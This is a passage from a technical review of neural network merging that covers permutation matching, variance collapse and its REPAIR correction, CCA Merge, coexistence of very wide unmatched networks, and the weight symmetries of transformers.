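⟨P(ℓ), WA(ℓ) P(ℓ−1) WB(ℓ)ᵀ + WA(ℓ+1)ᵀ P(ℓ+1) WB(ℓ+1)⟩

This is again an ordinary assignment problem. The first term compares the units' incoming weights and the second compares their outgoing weights. The algorithm visits the layers in random order, solves each layer's assignment, and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, because every change raises the score and there are finitely many orders, but it may not find the best one. In a few trials where the units had been shuffled in a known random order, it recovered the exact order within three or four passes.

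Outgoing weights matter because two units can receive nearly the same input while only one of them contributes to the output. In a small example from Ainsworth and colleagues, networks A and B both return their input x, but A routes it through unit 1 and B through unit 2. A method that works forward through the network and compares only incoming weights leaves both units in place, and the merged network returns about half of x. Repeated passes also matter. A merged ResNet-50 reached 51% accuracy on ImageNet when the algorithm ran until nothing changed, but only 7% after a single pass.

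**Learning the order.** The last method tries to minimise the merged network's loss. Gradient descent can't do this directly because orders change in jumps and have no gradient. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore keep an auxiliary set of weights that can change freely. At each step they find the reordering of B closest to these weights, average it with A, and compute the merged network's loss and its gradient. They then use a straight-through estimator, which applies the gradient to the auxiliary weights as if the reordering step did not exist.

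Learning the order gave the lowest barriers, but only by a small margin, and it took far more computation. Weight matching took 33 seconds for ResNet-50 and did about as well as activation matching, even though it uses no images.

### How the barrier depends on width and training

| Networks | Images | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | MNIST | None, with any of the three methods |
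| ResNet-20, normal width | CIFAR-10 | Remains |
| ResNet-20, 32 times normal width | CIFAR-10 | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Remains at normal width, smaller in wider networks |
| ResNet-50, normal width | ImageNet | 67% lower than without matching |

The wide ResNet-20 merge was the first between independently trained ResNets without a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues could not train a VGG-16 at eight times normal width because it did not fit in their hardware's memory. They suspected that ResNet-50 also needed more width to merge fully on ImageNet.

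A merged network can have no loss barrier and still be less accurate than the originals. Merging five MNIST networks reduced the test loss to 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals, but accuracy also fell slightly, from about 98.6% to 98.3%. The loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, and the merged network's confidence matched its accuracy better than the originals' did. Merging two networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100 produced the same pattern, with the merged network beating both on loss but not on accuracy.

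Width makes these successes harder to interpret. In a very wide layer, a unit in A may have a close match in B simply because B has so many units. The theorem about random weights shows that this can happen without any learning. A perfect merge at 32 times normal width is therefore weak evidence that networks of normal width learn matching units, especially since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that wide networks can merge without any matching.

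More width does not always help. Entezari and colleagues found that the barrier between unmatched networks first rises with width, peaks at about the size needed to fit the training data, and then falls. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, study two-layer networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They derive a double descent in the barrier after matching, which falls, rises and then falls again as width grows.

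Training also affects whether networks merge. Ainsworth and colleagues report that merging failed for plain MNIST networks when the learning rate was too low with stochastic gradient descent, or too high with Adam, a common variant. It also failed for VGG networks trained on MNIST, even though the task is easy, and for ConvNeXt, an image network design that allows surprisingly few reorderings of its units.

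Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barrier between plain networks on either MNIST or CIFAR-10 early in training, but it declined gradually as training went on. Frederik Benzing and colleagues showed in 2022 that an order found at the end of training can also connect the networks' random starting weights. A suitable order had therefore existed from the start, but Ainsworth and colleagues' search had not found it. The gradual decline does not necessarily mean that the networks only come to correspond as they learn. Benzing's result also suggests that a unit's random starting weights influence which unit it will eventually match.

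A failed search generally cannot refute the conjecture, because a better ordering of the units may still exist. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

They could, however, build two tiny networks by hand that no reordering connects. The task is to recognise points in a square for which x1 is negative and x2 is positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two units. Network A checks x2 in its first layer and passes x1 along for the second layer to check, while B does the reverse. On the square, both compute exactly

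−relu(x1) − relu(−x2)

and answer "yes" when this is not negative. There are only four ways to reorder B, and none removes the barrier. In the original order, for example, the weights +1 and −1 cancel throughout both hidden layers, so the average ignores its input and always answers "no".

The example shows that two networks can behave identically on all their data yet perform the same computation in different layers. Reordering units within layers cannot remove this difference. The example does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that successful merging depends not only on the architecture but also on a tendency of the training method, which they did not identify.

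### Why merged activations fade

Two early results appeared to conflict. In 2020, Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi matched standard ResNet-18 networks with a sophisticated method and still found an accuracy barrier of 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Two years later, *Git Re-Basin* reported no barrier for wide ResNets with simpler methods. In *REPAIR* (2022), Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues traced much of the difference to a side effect of averaging that they call variance collapse.

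Take a matched pair of units in the first layer, and suppose that each has a variance of 1 across the images before the nonlinear function. If the two units had learned exactly the same thing, their correlation would be 1. Jordan and colleagues found that about 0.4 is typical. The merged unit computes the average of the two, so its variance is

(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.7

The averaged unit responds less strongly to differences between images than either original. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but later layers receive these weakened signals and weaken them further by averaging again. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, ten layers would keep less than 3%, and a network whose late activations barely change cannot tell its inputs apart. In practice, the variance fell more than tenfold by the last layers of merged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, and almost to zero in a plain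 network with 35 layers.

The two earlier experiments used different normalisation layers, which keep activations on a stable scale. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, which applies a fixed scale after training, so the shrinkage accumulates. *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalisation, which recomputes the scale for every input, partly correcting the shrinkage as it arises.

The REPAIR method corrects it after merging. It records the mean and standard deviation of each selected unit in both originals, then rescales and shifts the merged unit so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of the two original values. In the example above, this means multiplying by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. Later layers need different factors, which Jordan and colleagues obtain by running about 5,000 training images through the merged network. They can build these factors into the network's weights,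 so the architecture stays the same. The table gives the accuracy of the midpoint between matched networks.

| Networks | Images | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times width, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times width, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 41.1% |
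| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18 networks scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so the barrier remaining after rescaling was about 1.5 points. Jordan and colleagues present this as a reduction from 16%, but that figure comes from Singh and Jaggi, who used a different matching method. With Jordan and colleagues' own matching, the midpoint was almost 30 points below the originals before rescaling. On ImageNet, the barrier after rescaling was still 20.1 points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 points for a ResNet-50 of double width.

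Entezari and colleagues had found that barriers rise steeply as networks get deeper. After rescaling, the barrier between matched VGG networks was small and roughly the same for 11 layers as for 19. Most of the rise in these networks therefore came from shrinkage accumulating across layers, rather than from deeper networks learning more varied solutions.

However, these results do not strictly confirm the conjecture that every point on the straight line between the matched networks has low loss. The rescaled network is not on that line, and the points that are on it still perform badly. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a correction like theirs appears necessary at practical widths, unless the networks use layer normalisation.

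The correlation of 0.4 may be the more informative number for judging whether the networks share units. At that correlation, a linear prediction of one unit from its match would explain only 16% of the unit's variance (0.4²). Someone who had interpreted a single unit in A could not safely apply that interpretation to its match in B.

### What matching lines up

If matched units are only loosely similar, it is not obvious why their average works at all. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked inside merged networks and found a simple regularity. In almost every layer, the merged network's activations point in the same direction as the average of the two originals' activations:

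c · f(ℓ)(λθA + (1 − λ)θB) = λ f(ℓ)(θA) + (1 − λ) f(ℓ)(θB)

Here f(ℓ) is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and c is a positive scale factor, usually close to 1. This property is called layerwise linear feature connectivity. It held whenever two networks merged without a barrier, whether they were matched after independent training or had split partway through a shared run. The result isn't trivial, because the activations of A and B were clearly different.

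A short calculation shows what this requires. Let HA and HB be the activations arriving at a layer, and suppose that the arriving activations have already averaged correctly. At the midpoint, the merged layer computes

½(WA + WB) · ½(HA + HB) = ¼(WAHA + WBHB + WAHB + WBHA)

The first two products are each network's weights applied to its own activations, and the last two are each network's weights applied to the other's. If the two sums are equal, the whole expression becomes ½(WAHA + WBHB), which is exactly the average of what the two layers compute separately. This condition is the same as

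(WA − WB)(HA − HB) = 0

The merge also depends on the nonlinear function, because averaging two values before applying relu can give a different result from averaging them afterwards. With 3 and 1, both orders give 2. With 3 and −1, averaging first gives 1, but averaging afterwards gives 1.5. The merge therefore works best when paired units are active on the same inputs.

Zhou and colleagues found that both conditions held approximately, even though the weights and activations each differed substantially. Weight matching reduces the difference between the weights and activation matching reduces the difference between the activations, which helps explain why both methods work. But the product of these differences can be zero when neither difference is, if the weights differ only in directions along which the activations agree. Two networks that merge perfectly may therefore still have different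 units. In a further experiment by Zhou and colleagues, most pairs that merged in this way could also exchange halves without a trained connecting layer.

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that matching reduced the distance between the weights by only about 7% for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and by 18% to 20% for plain networks on easier images. Yet the barriers at the midpoint were small or absent. Estimates based on the slope and curvature of the loss around each original network put the barrier at 2.96 for VGG-11 and 7.52 for ResNet-20, but the measured values were 0.035 and 0.167. Closeness therefore cannot explain these results, though it can explain why fine-tuned copies of one model merge.

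Ito and colleagues instead broke each layer's weights into simple components by singular value decomposition:

W = s1 u1 v1ᵀ + s2 u2 v2ᵀ + …

Each component detects one pattern v in the incoming activations, multiplies its strength by a singular value s, and writes a pattern u to the next layer. Reordering the units can change the patterns but not the singular values, so it can't exactly match two networks whose singular values differ. However, networks trained from different seeds had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers.

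Matching mainly aligned the patterns that had large singular values. The activations entering a layer also lay mostly along these patterns, at least in sufficiently wide networks, so these patterns largely determined what the layer did. The many minor patterns, which stayed unaligned, account for much of the distance between the networks' weights but have little effect on the output.

Even the leading patterns of matched VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks aligned only partly, scoring at most about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means complete alignment and unmatched networks score about 0. Separate training runs thus seem to share some dominant structure in each layer, but much else in the layer seems specific to each run.

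### Matching combinations of units

One-to-one matching assumes that if a feature has its own unit in one network, it also has its own unit in the other. But the other network could spread that feature over several units. Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Harmony in Diversity*, tested this with two ResNet-20 networks of eight times normal width, trained on CIFAR-100. A typical unit in one network had no near-perfect counterpart in the other but correlated fairly strongly with several units. Activation matching paired between 25% and 50% of the units with a partner other than the one they correlated with most, as in the small table of similarities above.

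CCA Merge instead matches combinations of units. It applies canonical correlation analysis to the activations of networks A and B to find a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has a complete set of shared coordinates. These define a linear map T from B's activations to A's. The method applies T to the layer's weights in B and the inverse of T to the weights that follow, then averages B's transformed weights with A's.

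The drawback of this flexibility is that the transformed B, unlike a reordered B, may compute a different function from the original, because mixing units before a ReLU is not the same as mixing them afterwards. The table gives the test accuracy after merging two networks.

| | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 (8× width), CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 (8× width), CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 (4× width), ImageNet |
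|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, average | 87.3% | 88.2% | 69.2% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Plain averaging | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 0.1% |
| Activation matching | 54.4% | 62.6% | 28.8% | 72.9% | 51.5% |
| Weight matching | 55.4% | 73.7% | 21.4% | 74.3% | 45.4% |
| CCA Merge | 82.7% | 84.4% | 31.8% | 75.1% | 63.6% |

CCA Merge did best in every column, which supports the idea that networks share combinations of units more than they share single units. Its advantage was 27 points for the ordinary VGG-11 but less than one point for the wide ResNet-20. The VGG comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because Horoi and colleagues describe a correction for variance collapse only for the ResNets, and Jordan and colleagues had found small barriers between reordered VGG networks after rescaling them. Some of the deficit of one-to-one matching could therefore come from variance collapse rather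 than poor matches.

Neither approach merges narrow networks well. Two ResNet-20 networks of normal width each score 69% on CIFAR-100, but the best merge reaches only 32%. Narrow networks may learn different features because they have room for fewer. Or they may share features in a form that these maps don't capture, such as the same operation carried out in different layers.

Success with CCA Merge is evidence that the two layers have related geometry. Unlike success with reordering, it isn't evidence that they have the same units, because T is a general linear map. It also provides little evidence about the single-region conjecture, because the transformed B is no longer just a reordered version of a network that training found.

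### Three or more networks

A matching method might find an ordering of two networks' units that happens to give a good average without revealing any structure the networks share. Ito and colleagues checked for this with a third network. They matched networks B and C each to network A, then measured the barrier between B and C, which they had never matched to each other. If the matching had lined up something common to all three, B and C should also merge.

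One experiment compared weight matching with a method that learns the order of units by directly reducing the merged network's loss. The second method was a later version of the approach in *Git Re-Basin*, with a different search procedure. Both methods gave low loss barriers between network A and its partners, but their results differed sharply on the untested pair.

| Networks | Images | Accuracy barrier between B and C, weight matching | Accuracy barrier between B and C, learned order |
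|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 10.1 points | 32.0 points |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 7.2 points | 34.5 points |
| Plain network | Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothes | 4.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Plain network | MNIST | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |

The learned orders barely aligned the leading patterns for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, with scores of 0.04 and 0.01. A low barrier between two networks can therefore come from an order tailored to that pair, and is not enough to show that their units correspond. Weight matching did find something common to all three networks, but the remaining barriers of 7 and 10 points show that the correspondence was incomplete.

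Another check is to follow a unit around a loop of networks. Suppose that pairwise matching sends A's unit 1 to B's unit 4, B's unit 4 to C's unit 2, and C's unit 2 back to A's unit 3. These matches cannot all pair the same unit in different networks. Crisostomi (2026) points out in *Model Merging* that matching networks in pairs does not prevent such contradictions. His method, C²M³, reorders every network's units to fit one shared list and derives all the pairwise matches from that list, so every loop returns to where it began. This improved accuracy by up to 20% when merging five networks. However, because the method imposes consistency, a consistent result is not in itself evidence that the networks have the same units. The merged network's performance is better evidence.

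By that measure, one-to-one matching gets worse quickly as networks are added. Horoi and colleagues merged up to five VGG-11 networks by aligning each of them to one reference network. With more than three networks, every method they compared with CCA Merge fell below 20% accuracy, including *Git Re-Basin*'s algorithm for merging many networks, which repeatedly matches each network to the average of the others. CCA Merge stayed at around 80%, losing less than three points between two networks and five. Correcting for variance collapse might narrow this gap too, but it seems unlikely that five networks could merge so well under linear maps unless their layers shared much of their geometry.

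## Very wide networks that merge without matching

Merging two networks doesn't always require their units to correspond. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (October 2025), Akira Ito and colleagues made ordinary image classifiers 16 or 32 times wider, trained pairs of them from different random starting weights, averaged each pair's weights without reordering the units, and kept most of the accuracy. Researchers had generally assumed that width helps merging because a wider network has more possible ways to order its units, and so a better chance that one of them works.

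### Barriers with and without matching

The table gives the barriers at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs of networks. Accuracy barriers are in percentage points.

| Network | Images | Accuracy barrier, unmatched | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, unmatched | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 16 times width | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
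| Plain, 16 times width | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, 16 times width | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times width | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Matching gave a higher barrier in three of the four rows. But the barriers varied a lot between pairs of networks (1.3 ± 1.6 against 7.0 ± 3.7 for VGG-11), so it is safer to conclude only that matching did not help at these widths, though it did help narrower networks. The researchers also shuffled the units of both networks at random before averaging them, and the widest networks still merged well. Merging these networks therefore can't depend on units in the same position resembling each other.

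Two corrections contributed to these results. After merging VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the researchers recomputed the batch normalisation statistics on training images, much as in *REPAIR*. They also rescaled every network's logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities, choosing the scale on a fifth of the test images and measuring the loss on the rest. Without this rescaling, the merged networks had a higher loss than the originals even when their accuracy was about the same.

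### Two computations in one network

By the calculation in the previous section, an averaged layer computes

¼(WAHA + WBHB + WAHB + WBHA)

where WA and WB are the two networks' weights and HA and HB are the activations arriving at the layer. In very wide unmatched networks, the last two products are close to zero. Each network's activations fall in directions to which the other network's next-layer weights do not respond, a property that *Do We Really Need Permutations?* names reciprocal orthogonality. Only ¼(WAHA + WBHB) remains, so the two computations run side by side without disturbing each other.

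A layer of four units is enough to show this. Networks A and B both compute relu(x1) − relu(x2), but they use different units, and each leaves its remaining units at zero.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | relu(x1) | relu(x2) | 0 | 0 | unit 1 − unit 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | relu(x1) | relu(x2) | unit 3 − unit 4 |
| Average | ½relu(x1) | ½relu(x2) | ½relu(x1) | ½relu(x2) | ½(unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 − unit 4) |

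On the input (3, 1), A and B both output 2, and the average outputs 1, half the correct answer. The same halving would occur if B computed a different function. If B added its two units instead of subtracting them, it would output 4, and the merged network would output 1.5, half the mean of 2 and 4.

The nonlinear function must also treat the two signals separately, so that applying relu to their sum gives the same result as applying it to each and then adding. This holds when the networks use different units, because each unit then carries only one network's signal. If both conditions hold and the biases are negligible, layer l of the mixture at λ outputs

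λ^l f(l)(A) + (1 − λ)^l f(l)(B)

where f(l) is the list of activations at that layer. The researchers call this layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. At equal weights, layer l outputs 2^(−l) times the sum of the two networks' activations, or 2^(1−l) times their mean. The signal shrinks at every layer because averaging halves each network's weights, and the layer also receives an input that the earlier layers have already shrunk.

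A plain network with three hidden layers has four layers of weights, so its merged logits are 2^(−3), or one eighth, of the originals' mean. The merged network picks the same class as an ensemble that averages the logits, but with far less confidence. If there are two classes and the mean logits favour the right one by 8, the ensemble gives that class a probability of 0.9997 and has a loss of 0.0003. Dividing the logits by eight cuts the lead to 1 and the probability to 0.73, and raises the loss to 0.31. Multiplying by eight restores the original values. The loss needed this rescaling, but the accuracy did not because the predicted class stays the same. Activations shrank exponentially with depth in the plain networks but not in VGG-11 or ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation restored the activations' scale in those two.

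Away from the midpoint, one network quickly dominates. At λ = ¾ in a four-layer network, the mixture is an ensemble that weights A 3⁴ = 81 times as heavily as B.

The measurements fit this account. In the widest networks, the merged logits pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of the originals' logits. Applying A's weights to the merged network's activations also gave nearly the same direction as applying them to A's own activations. A probe that reads a direction A's next layer uses should therefore still work on the merged network, after rescaling. The same probe would pick up almost nothing in B, the other parent.

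### Why width and weight decay matter

The rank of a table of weights is the number of independent directions it responds to. Suppose A's weights respond to ten directions in a layer of 512 units. If B's activations pointed in a random direction, about 2% of their squared length would lie within those ten. In a layer of 8,192 units, the share would be about 0.1%. Real activations are not random, but the measured interference still fell with width in every layer except the first, where both networks receive the same image.

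Most units in the wide networks also carried very little signal, and the strongly active units of two networks overlapped less as width increased. This would explain why random shuffling does no harm. In the four-unit example, a random order for B keeps its two active units separate from A's only one time in six. If the layer had 1,000 units and each network used two, they would stay separate 99.6% of the time.

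Low rank depends on how the networks were trained, and particularly on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, explain why this could help merging. In the simplest case, a predictor that just takes a weighted sum of its inputs, the weights after t steps are

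θt = (1 − ημ)^t θ0 + Σ αi xi

where η is the learning rate, μ is the strength of the weight decay, θ0 is the random starting weights, and the last term is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The starting weights fade, leaving only directions that occur in the training data. The predictor then ignores any input at right angles to all of its training inputs. Adding the weights of two predictors trained on mutually perpendicular inputs therefore leaves each one's answers on its own data unchanged. Without weight decay, the leftover random weights would respond to the other predictor's inputs and add noise.

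Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove similar results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and for deep networks without nonlinear functions. For deep ReLU networks, they cover only exactly perpendicular inputs and unlimited training. Their theorems also concern two datasets with different inputs, whereas the very wide classifiers were trained on the same images. The theorems therefore illustrate how weight decay can remove interference, but don't prove that it must do so in those classifiers.

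Experiments support the connection. The main results in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* used a weight decay of 0.003. At 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers, and neither of the two conditions for coexistence held. A sentence in the appendix states the opposite relation, which seems to be a mistake. Training with Sophia, which also uses the curvature of the loss, gave more accurate networks but higher barriers. The researchers did not retune the settings for Sophia, so the comparison may be unfair to it, but it suggests that networks that merge easily are not necessarily better trained.

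Wide networks also tolerate random changes to their weights, but this doesn't seem to explain why they merge. When the researchers moved A's weights in a random direction by the distance between A and B, accuracy and hidden activations both barely changed in wide networks, whereas A's activations are not that similar to B's. Tolerance of random changes also wouldn't explain why the merged logits shrink.

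### Searching for less interference

Narrower networks interfere more, but a suitable reordering can reduce this. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, a follow-up from November 2026, searched each layer for the reordering P of B's units that minimises

‖WA P hB‖² + ‖WB Pᵀ hA‖²

Here hA and hB are the layer's activations, WA and WB are the next layer's weights, and the average runs over about 500 unlabelled images. Unlike weight matching, which pairs similar units, this search looks for an order in which each network's activations produce little signal through the other's weights. Each layer can be solved separately, because reordering the next layer's units doesn't change the length of its input signal. The problem is harder than an ordinary assignment problem because P appears twice in each term. The search therefore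 allows blends of several orders, adjusts the blend step by step to reduce interference, and then rounds it to a single order. A second version needs no images because it uses the previous layer's weights in place of the activations.

The table gives test accuracy for the version that uses activations.

| Network | Images | Originals | Unmatched | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
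| Plain, 512 units per layer | MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Plain, 512 units per layer | Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, normal width | CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times width | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, twice normal width | CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 32 times width | CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

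The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 matters most because it shows that coexistence doesn't require an enormous network. Even the unmatched average scored 60.9%, whereas Horoi and colleagues found 10.5% for VGG-11 of normal width. Strong weight decay and recomputed normalisation probably explain much of the difference. If so, how badly raw averaging fails depends substantially on the training recipe.

Once the interference is gone, adding the two networks' weights works as well as averaging them. Adding keeps each network's weights at full size, so the merged logits are the sum of the originals' logits and don't shrink with depth. After rescaling the logits, Ito and colleagues found low loss throughout the triangle whose corners are A, the reordered B and their sum.

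They then used addition to merge networks trained on different data. One pair was a plain network trained on MNIST digits and another trained on Fashion-MNIST clothes. In other pairs, each network had learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For ResNet-20 at 16 times normal width, the merged network scored 83.3% on test images from all ten classes. An ensemble of the originals scored 79.5%, and MuDSC-Align, which pairs units with similar weights and activations, scored 65.3%. The merged plain networks and VGG-11 networks did slightly worse than their ensembles but much better than any method that combines similar units. Weight matching did worse than no matching in every case, presumably because lining up similar units makes each network's weights respond to the other's activations.

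The task is easier than it sounds because the merged network doesn't have to identify which half of the classes an image came from. Each CIFAR-10 network has five outputs, and the two networks share them, so after merging, the first output stands for both aeroplanes and dogs.

These merges still undermine the common inference that networks represent their inputs alike if they can be averaged successfully. A network for digits and a network for clothes can merge because they don't interfere with each other, though there is little reason to expect them to share most of their features. Crisostomi describes successful averaging as a sign that the low-loss region containing the networks is more convex than researchers usually believe. That may be true, but it concerns the loss at different points in weight space, not how the networks represent their inputs.

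Coexistence isn't evidence that networks differ, either. In the four-unit example, A and B are exact reorderings of each other, and they merge without matching because their active units don't overlap. Weight decay, which makes coexistence possible, may even make networks more alike if Braun and colleagues' result on the smallest weights that solve a task extends beyond simple linear networks. Networks that merge through coexistence could have identical, partly similar or unrelated representations.

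It also weakens the three-network check from the previous section, because networks that are wide enough could pass it through coexistence alone. Coexistence might also help explain why orders learned by minimising the merged loss gave low barriers but barely aligned the networks' leading patterns.

### Asymmetric networks that agree on their units

Unmatched networks can also merge because their units do correspond. Bürgin and colleagues study networks whose architecture gives each unit a lasting identity. They write a layer's weights as

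F + D ⊙ W

where W holds the trainable weights, F holds fixed random numbers, and D scales or switches off individual trainable weights (⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry). Every run starts from a different W but uses the same F and D.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether networks merge without matching when some of each unit's incoming weights are frozen at random values. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) instead adds a fixed random number to every weight and reports similar results for merging on MNIST.

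A small example shows why separate runs might assign the same features to the same units. Suppose unit 1 has fixed weights (3, 0), unit 2 has fixed weights (0, 3), and the layer needs one unit with total weights (4, 0) and another with (0, 4). If each unit takes the feature closest to its fixed weights, the trainable parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their squares add up to 2. If the units swap features, the trainable parts are (−3, 4) and (4, −3), and their squares add up to 50. Weight decay favours small trainable weights, and therefore the first assignment, in every run. In an ordinary network without fixed weights, the squares add up to 32 for both assignments, so the choice between them is left to chance. Bürgin and colleagues call units identifiable when independent runs consistently give them the same features.

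The experiments used plain networks on MNIST and ResNet-20 networks of eight times normal width on CIFAR-10. With large frozen weights, the plain networks merged without matching, and the ResNets partly did. Ordinary plain networks of the same size had high barriers, so width alone does not explain the result. Setting the frozen weights to zero also left a high barrier, because zeroing them rules out exact reorderings but not the looser symmetries that depend on the data.

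Bürgin and colleagues also directly measured how well same-numbered units in two networks agree. They added up the correlations between these units, then did the same after reordering one network's units, using both the best order they could find and random orders. With large enough fixed weights, the original order scored nearly as well as the best one found, and random orders scored much lower.

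Whether units are identifiable also depends on the data. If a layer has m units and its inputs vary in k independent directions, the smallest gap between two units' fixed parts is roughly proportional to √k · m^(−2/k). When this gap is small, two units can swap features with little penalty. The table shows the result for artificial data and 64 units, with two pairs of networks in each row.

| Directions in the data (k) | √k · m^(−2/k) | Drop in accuracy at the midpoint |
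|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

The runs share their fixed weights, much as fine-tuned models share their pretraining, so this agreement is not good evidence that networks converge by themselves. Two units with the same large fixed weights would respond similarly even before training. Fixed weights also restrict learning. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the trainable part stays small, a two-layer network remains close to one with random features and cannot learn certain functions well.

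### Telling coexistence from agreement

A low barrier cannot distinguish these two explanations, but other measurements can.

| Measurement | If the networks coexist | If their units agree |
|---|---|---|
| A's weights applied to B's activations | Almost no signal | A signal similar to the one from A's own activations |
| Strongly active units | Mostly different in A and B | Mostly the same in A and B |
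| Correlation between same-numbered units | Far below that of the best order | Close to that of the best order |
| Randomly shuffling B's units before merging | Does no harm | Prevents merging, unless the networks are also wide enough to coexist |

The most direct test is to apply each network's weights to the other's activations, which gives the products WAHB and WBHA. Matched networks merge when WAHB + WBHA equals WAHA + WBHB, while coexistence requires WAHB and WBHA to be zero. Both conditions could hold only if WAHA + WBHB were also zero, meaning the networks' own signals cancelled out. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that the very wide unmatched networks clearly failed the condition for matched networks in every layer after the first. After weight matching, the strongly active units of the two networks overlapped much more. Real pairs may partly satisfy both conditions, so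 the size of each product is more informative than labeling a pair as matched or coexisting.

Shrinking activations are a weaker clue. Coexistence produces them, but so does averaging loosely matched units, as Jordan and colleagues found.

The direct evidence for coexistence comes from small image classifiers, usually with three pairs per setting. Unmatched merging also worked on CIFAR-100, but only in very wide networks, and a network 32 times as wide has about 1,000 times as many weights. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* cautions that linear mode connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision. In a small vision transformer, fixed weights raised the accuracy of the unmatched average, but it stayed well below that of the original networks.

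A few small counterexamples are enough to show that a successful merge does not require similar representations, but they don't establish how often coexistence explains merges between larger networks. To find out, researchers would have to measure, for each pair, how strongly each network's weights respond to the other's activations.

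## Transformers trained from different random starts

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. There are more ways to change a transformer's weights without affecting what it computes than there are for the classifiers above, and reordering units accounts for only some of them. Two transformers could therefore share their internal structure and still fail to merge after the best possible reordering.

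### What can change without changing the output

A transformer breaks a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. A vision transformer does the same with patches of an image. These vectors make up the residual stream. Each layer reads them, computes an update and adds it on:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + F(ℓ)(norm(x(ℓ)))

where norm rescales a vector to a standard length. There are two kinds of layer. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, through hidden units like those of a plain network. An attention layer moves information between tokens, using several heads that work side by side. To decide how much the token with vector x should take from the token with vector y, a head computes the score

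x WQ WKᵀ yᵀ

where WQ holds the query weights and WK the key weights. A function called softmax turns the scores for all the tokens into shares that add up to 1. The head then adds y WV WO, multiplied by y's share, to the vector of the first token. WV and WO are the value and output weights.

| Part | Change that leaves the function intact | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of a feed-forward layer | Any reordering | The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately |
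| Attention heads | Any reordering | The layer adds up the heads' outputs |
| Query and key weights | WQ becomes WQ M, WK becomes WK (M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible M | Only the product WQ WKᵀ affects the scores |
| Value and output weights | WV becomes WV M, WO becomes M⁻¹ WO | Only the product WV WO affects the output |
| Residual stream | Any rotation or reflection, the same in every layer | A rotation keeps lengths the same, so it passes through norm unchanged |

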